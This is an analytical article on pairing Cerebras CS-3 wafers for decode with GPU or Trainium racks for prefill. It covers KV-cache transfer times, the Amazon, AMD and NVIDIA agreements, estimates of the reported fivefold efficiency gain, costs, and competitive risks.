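A prompt of 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B produces about 42 GB of cache at 16-bit precision. One CS-3 can receive 150 GB/s, so the transfer would take 0.28 seconds.

In practice the cache would go to several wafers at once. Four wafers can hold the model's weights, but they have at most 36 GB left over, which is too little for this cache. With five wafers, each holds 16 layers and receives 8.4 GB of the cache in 0.06 seconds. The GPUs also have to send the cache fast enough. Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 rack has a network link of about 100 GB/s, so eight of them could keep up with five wafers, but one could not.

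Newer models have much less cache to send. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model, limits three of every four attention layers to recent text. The same change would cut Llama's cache for a long prompt to about a quarter of its size. Kimi K3 goes further, with the compressed 8-bit cache that Chieng describes.

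| Cache for 128,000 tokens | Size | Over one CS-3's links | Split over the model's wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | 42 GB | 280 ms | 56 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8-bit | 21 GB | 140 ms | 28 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit, three in four layers limited to recent text | 10.5 GB | 70 ms | 14 ms |
| Kimi K3, 8-bit | 2.2 GB | 15 ms | 0.5 ms |

The last column assumes five wafers for Llama and 59 for K3. K3's total includes about 0.4 GB for the fixed-size tables of its linear-attention layers, which the GPUs have to send even for a very short prompt.

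These times are short compared with the prefill itself. A 128,000-token prompt takes about 39 million billion calculations on Llama 3.1 70B. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs running at half their 16-bit peak would need about 4.4 seconds, so even the slowest transfer in the table adds only 6% to the wait. The transfer needn't delay the first token, because the GPUs have already produced it and could send it to the user immediately. The pause would then come before the second token.

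The GPUs can also start sending the cache before they finish computing it. Momento's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* describes streaming it layer by layer, so that the first layer's keys and values cross the network while the GPUs compute the second layer's. At the end, only the last layer's keys and values still have to be sent. For Llama, that is 0.5 GB, which takes about 4 milliseconds over one CS-3's links.

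The transfer matters more for coding agents, which resend nearly the same text at every step. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to a 128,000-token conversation and the GPUs have kept the earlier cache, they can prefill the new tokens in only about 0.1 seconds. But wafers have little room to store caches between steps, so the full 42 GB may have to cross the network again. Receiving it over one CS-3's links would take almost three times as long as the prefill. Five wafers could receive it in about half the prefill time, and the delay would nearly disappear with K3's cache.

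Network congestion could make all of these times longer. A busy set of wafers could also leave a finished cache waiting for space.

### Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA

Amazon (2026) announced its agreement with Cerebras on 13 March. Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, would process prompts and Cerebras's CS-3s would decode, connected by Amazon's network. Customers would get access through Bedrock, where AWS rents out AI models, within "the next couple of months". In August Cerebras said it expected the service to be available in the first quarter of 2027. The two companies had signed a definitive agreement by June, according to MarketBeat (2026), so AWS doesn't seem to have dropped the plan despite the delay.

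Shilov (2026), in *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*, reported Cerebras's July agreement with AMD. The agreement pairs the wafers with Helios, AMD's rack of GPUs, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the companies would install Helios in Cerebras's data centres before the end of the year. The AMD pairing is the only one for which Cerebras has published a result. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, writes that AMD Instinct GPUs and CS-3s were serving customers together in November, but doesn't say whether those GPUs were in Helios racks.

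NVIDIA joined on 1 December. Its GB300 racks process the prompts, CS-3s generate the tokens, and NVIDIA's Dynamo software schedules the requests and controls where caches are kept. Cerebras's KVPortal moves each cache. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), it runs on the GPUs and uses remote direct memory access. With this method, the network hardware writes into the other machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system for each piece of data.

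NVIDIA says that customers have begun installing the combined system in their own data centres and that Cerebras's cloud will offer it before the end of 2026. The plan for 2027 adds Vera Rubin racks and the CS-4 and CS-5. The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) notes that the companies didn't disclose the financial terms. The companies also published no speed, power or cost figures for the pairing and named no customers.

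### Where does the fivefold gain come from?

Talpade reports that adding AMD GPUs gave five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3s alone, without reducing the speed for each user. Cerebras measured this on 14 November, over about four hours, as it switched one of its public gpt-oss-120b services from one setup to the other.

Talpade gives only a ratio, without the tokens per second, power draw, number of GPUs or cost. The result comes from a live service, so a change in customer traffic that afternoon could have affected the ratio. The comparison is with wafers alone, so it doesn't show how the pair would perform against GPUs alone.

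A rough model shows that a gain of this size is plausible. In the MeshRT tests, processing one prompt token took the wafers 47% as long as generating one output token. GPUs of equal power needed a 22nd of that, or 2.1%. If a service processes r new prompt tokens for every output token, moving them to GPUs multiplies its output per megawatt by

(1 + 0.47r) ÷ (1 + 0.021r)

| New prompt tokens per output token | Share of time that wafers alone spend on prefill | Gain in output per megawatt |
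|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 79% | 4.1 times |
| 11 | 84% | 5.0 times |
| 30 | 93% | 9.2 times |

So the reported gain would need about 11 prompt tokens per output token, not counting prompt tokens already cached, which is an ordinary mix for a public service. Most of the gain comes from how poorly the wafers do prefill. If Cerebras's own software processed prompts four times as fast as MeshRT, the gain could never exceed 5.5 times, and reaching five times would take nearly 400 prompt tokens per output token. Cerebras's prefill is therefore probably not much better than MeshRT's, unless the AMD GPUs were far more efficient than the H200s in those tests or much of the gain came from no longer interrupting decode.

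The choice of prefill chip has little effect on the gain. At 11 prompt tokens per output token, the GPUs use only 19% of the power, and making them twice as efficient would raise the gain from 5.0 to 5.5 times. This may be why Cerebras could forecast the same fivefold gain for Trainium in March, in *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026), eight months before it measured the AMD system. The NVIDIA pairing will probably show a similar gain.

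At the same speeds, wafers alone would cost an estimated $2.44 per million output tokens in MeshRT's throughput setting, with eight prompt tokens per output token. GPUs could process those eight million prompt tokens for about $0.09, assuming they cost as much as B200s but are only as fast per watt as H200s. Using GPUs for the prompts would lower the total to $0.60, excluding the cost of the network.

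| System, including prefill | Per-user speed, tokens/s | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| B200s | 243 | $0.43 |
| B200s | 330 | $0.90 |
| Wafers alone | 564 | $2.44 |
| Wafers with GPUs for prefill | 564 | $0.60 |

On these numbers, the pair is cheaper than B200s running at 330 tokens per second and gives each user 70% more speed. The estimate assumes that both halves of the system are always busy, which is harder to arrange with two kinds of machine. If customers start sending longer prompts, the wafers sit idle while the GPUs process them, and if customers ask for longer answers, the GPUs sit idle. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* says the split suits large, stable workloads for this sort of reason, and that AWS will also offer CS-3s that do both jobs. Operators can give spare GPUs other work, as NVIDIA points out, but idle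 wafers are harder to reuse.

### Complementary machines, or a premium niche?

The companies say the two designs complement each other, and the arithmetic supports this. The agreements could also be read as confining wafers to a small, expensive part of the market. NVIDIA writes that the combined system is for "the premium range of the inference market". Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, said much the same about the AWS service: "If you want slow inference, there will be cheaper ways to go."

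Both readings seem right to me­asure different things: the pairing fixes the wafer's prefill and leaves its decode cost where it was.

 

A customer who accepts 86 tokens per second can still buy tokens from B200s at $0.15 per million, a quarter of what they cost from the wafer-GPU pair. Cerebras's customers are therefore still people who pay for speed, but Cerebras can now serve those who send long prompts without losing money on each prompt.

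Pairing doesn't solve the memory problem either, because the 59 wafers that serve K3 hold at most 190 long requests whichever machine processes the prompts. SemiAnalysis suggests also using chips with HBM to keep the caches and compute attention during decode, as NVIDIA's GPUs do for Groq's chips. The CS-4's new link modules would make this easier by simplifying connections to other systems, but every token would still need the same round trips. Talpade ranks this arrangement below the prefill split for speed.

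A bigger risk for Cerebras is that another chip could take over the decode half. NVIDIA already sells such a chip in its Groq-based LPX rack, and one use it describes for the rack is the same job that the CS-3 does in the new agreement. SambaNova and Intel announced a system in April 2026 that can take over decode from any GPU, according to ABI Research. NVIDIA hasn't explained why it wants both the LPX and Cerebras. It may be short of fast decode capacity. It sells GPUs and keeps its scheduling software in use whichever chip handles decode.

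NVIDIA probably doesn't sell many GPUs this way, though. A GB300 rack has about as much 16-bit arithmetic capacity as the 160 H200s in the MeshRT tests. At eight prompt tokens per output token, one rack could supply about 47 CS-3s running gpt-oss-120b, so roughly nine tenths of the hardware spending would go to Cerebras. Longer prompts would increase NVIDIA's share, because at 30 prompt tokens per output token a rack could supply only about 12 CS-3s.

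Amazon has gone furthest towards replacing its partner, Cerebras. On the day of the NVIDIA announcement, AWS introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with Amazon's own SRAM chip for decode. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 with the new chip. In May, Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a model of similar size, on Cerebras's wafers. Amazon's peak is more than twice that, but it comes from the company's own tests. AWS customers can already use Trainium3SR in a limited preview, months before the wafers are due on Bedrock.
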